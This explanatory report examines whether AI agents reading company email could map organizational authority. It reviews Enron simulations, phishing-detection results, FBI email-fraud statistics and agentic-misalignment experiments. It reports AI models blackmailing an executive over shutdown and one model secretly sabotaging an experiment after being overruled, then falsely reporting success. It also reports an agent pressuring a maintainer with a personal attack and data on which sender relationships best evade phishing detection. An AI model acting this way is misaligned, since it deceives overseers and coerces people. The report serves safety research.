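An agent planning ahead could also use predictions of how people will respond, including who will forward a message, whom they will consult and who will stay silent. Miao and colleagues tested something similar by giving language models the roles of 149 Enron employees, with a professional profile and up to 32 days of real messages for each, and letting them email one another for eight simulated days.

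The models wrote plausible messages but reproduced the network's overall structure poorly. One test compared the ten best-connected people on each simulated day with the ten in the real data. The two lists shared about two names (an overlap score of 0.11), compared with about one (0.06) for a randomly rewired network.

The simulated employees also answered one another too readily. The share of links that ran in both directions was off by about 44 percentage points, compared with 17 for the random network. Over longer periods, activity died out because hardly anyone started a new conversation. Real employees write when a customer complains or a deadline moves, and nothing like that happened in the simulation.

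Adding real messages from 10% of the employees, together with a statistical model of message timing, raised the overlap score to 0.28, or about four shared names. But a statistical model of message timing without a language model scored 0.27, so using the content of the messages added almost nothing on this measure.

A profile and a month of mail weren't enough for GPT-4o mini, the model used in the simulations, to predict how a company's communication would unfold. It is a small model from 2024, so current models might do much better. A model that predicts badly could still describe an existing network by counting its messages.

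### Finding out who decides

Much of the information an agent needs about decisions may already be in writing. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a startup. The files included a note from a lawyer telling the founder not to send investors a payment notice until the lawyer had approved the figure, so anyone who read it would know that the lawyer had a veto.

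The model used the information in opposite ways in different runs, so knowing who had authority didn't determine whose side it took. In one run, it helped the founder omit a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself from a reply to an investor. In another, it reported its findings to the lawyer unprompted, and later warned investors even though the founder had told it to stop.

Researchers wrote these files for the simulation, so the important clues were recent, clear and close together. A real company's mail might contain an approval rule from 2019, an exception from 2022 and no record of the conversation in which someone cancelled both.

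Influence that isn't written down would be harder for an agent to find. When the best model tested on company chat estimated what people know, its average error was 21 points out of 100, and that task seems easier than estimating whom they can persuade.

An agent also may not gain as much as a person from understanding the network. The well-informed employees in Krackhardt's study, whom colleagues saw as more powerful, could call in favors and build alliances over lunch. An agent working through its user's account might be able to draw on the user's relationships, but colleagues might respond differently if they knew they were dealing with software.

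### Keeping the map current

An agent with continuing mailbox access can update its map of the organization every day, whereas a map built from a stolen archive starts going out of date immediately. But daily updates don't help much if the agent gives old messages too much weight.

Suppose engineer E1 exchanges one message a day with manager M1, who then leaves and is replaced by someone who writes with E1 at the same rate. A month later, an agent that counts the last 90 days of mail would still find 60 messages with M1 and 30 with the replacement. The replacement's count would exceed M1's only after 45 days. An agent that read the announcement of M1's departure could correct its map of the organization on the first day.

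An old map of someone's relationships should be most reliable for their closest contacts, so those probably need correcting less often. In the public figure's archive, Di Cursi and colleagues found that the inner layers generally kept more of their members from one year to the next than the outer layers did. The map can be wrong about formal authority even when a manager keeps writing to the same people, because a company can take away the manager's right to approve spending overnight.

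More history isn't always better either. When Miao and colleagues gave their simulated employees longer message histories, the benefit faded beyond a moderate length. A few recent weeks may predict ordinary communication better than several older years.

### Whether knowing the network helps a plan succeed

In the most direct test of this, the same researchers simulated deceptive emails inside the Enron network. Some simulated employees sent deceptive messages from internal accounts, and the others, which were language models instructed to watch for phishing, had to tell these apart from ordinary mail.

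An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the recipients were only guessing. Detection depended heavily on the relationship between sender and target:

| Sender and target | Detection AUC |
|---|---|
| Random colleagues | 0.812 |
| Sender and their most frequent contact | 0.734 |
| Teammates | 0.621 |
| Manager and direct report | 0.563 |
| People who link two different units | 0.524 |
| Skip-level manager and indirect report | 0.463 |

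A skip-level manager is the boss of someone's boss. Each figure is based on 100 deceptive emails, so the margin of error is at least about 0.06, and 0.463 isn't clearly different from guessing. The gap between 0.463 and 0.812 is far too large to be due to chance.

Miao and colleagues suggest that links between units are easy to exploit because colleagues in different units rely on formal email, while teammates often use other channels. If so, an unusual email from a teammate would stand out more than one from another unit.

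The results support the idea that knowing the hierarchy helps, but they don't isolate the effect of that knowledge. A message from a skip-level manager's account carries that manager's authority even if the sender hasn't studied the rest of the network. The models also chose the targets that fitted each relationship, so some pairs may not have had that relationship at Enron.

Access to more mailboxes made less difference. AUC was 0.683 when three accounts pooled their message histories and 0.734 when a single account wrote to its most frequent contact. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different targets, but it suggests that one mailbox can provide much of what a deceptive message needs.

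Nobody has tested whether people would respond as these models did. An employee might call the manager, ask a colleague at the next desk or notice that the manager never writes on Sundays. But people also get tired and hurry, and they may find it harder than a language model to question their boss's boss.

A cleaner experiment could use harmless tasks, such as getting a routine request approved. Researchers could give the same agent an accurate map, a scrambled map or no map, and compare how often it succeeded. If the scrambled map worked as well as the accurate one, the agent's success would have to come from something else, such as good writing or persistence.

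### What criminals gain from mailboxes

Human intruders offer some real-world evidence. In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate an account to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud cost victims more. In 2024 there were 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses.

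The 2025 figures average about $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for phishing and spoofing. What criminals read in mailboxes explains at most part of the difference, because businesses make larger payments than individuals do and the category includes scams in which nobody broke into an account.

The FBI reported in a 2020 notice that intruders search compromised email accounts for evidence of financial transactions and use the address books to find further targets. Its *Business Email Compromise* page also describes intruders using genuine billing conversations to make a payment request seem routine.

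Fraudsters usually need only a narrow set of facts. In March 2025, a person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email that appeared to come from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The deception depended on the pending sale and the title company's part in it, not on who had influence inside the company. These crimes are therefore better evidence for the value of tracing the decisions behind one payment than for that of mapping an organization.

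The figures also can't show how often intruders succeed, because nobody knows the number of attempts. Victims who lose money have a reason to complain, but most people who delete a suspicious request don't. If all 24,768 complaints reported successful attempts, the success rate would be about 25% with 100,000 attempts and 0.25% with 10 million.

So far, only 135 of the complaints have mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of the total. These figures are probably too low, because the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if it refers to AI, and a victim may be unable to tell who or what wrote an email.

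### Agents that acted on what they read

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that an AI agent chooses in pursuit of its own aims. In one scenario, models had access to a fictional company's email, which showed that someone planned to shut them down and contained compromising information about that person. Some models used the information to blackmail the person.

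The experiment showed that a model could find a fact in a mailbox and use it as leverage. It provided little evidence about whether a model could map an organization, because the models needed only two facts about one person, both stated in the text.

Later results on the original tests are much better, but they depend on the training data. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three scenarios of this kind, including blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar situations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well.

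They also warn against relying too much on a good test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication of two of the 2025 scenarios, with 48 responses from four models. The models clearly refused to take part in corporate espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some responses ran out of space, but those were also refusing. This is encouraging, but the scenarios had been public for about a year, and the paper calls for harder and less familiar ones.

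The 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues were less familiar, and one comes close to the concern about oversight. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment. It learned from the team's messages that the decision was final and that the project lead had restricted its right to post in the channel where the team discussed decisions. It concluded that canceling the job would alert her and the others, who would probably restart it. Instead, it secretly altered the experiment and reported that the run had succeeded.

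In 20 runs of this scenario, Gemini interfered 19 times and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One other model hid an unauthorized action once, and the remaining ten hid none in 200 runs. Several of those models intervened without permission but told the team.

These rates don't predict how often such things happen in real companies. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one partly by testing it on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, though not the one described above, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test.

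Agents have also put pressure on real people. An OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library, to try to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. The agent didn't need to work out who had blocked it, since he had rejected the code himself.

In the simulated laboratory, the agent, Gemini, had to work out who would notice, and reading the team's messages helped it choose a less noticeable method. But it admitted what it had done when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left out any changes.
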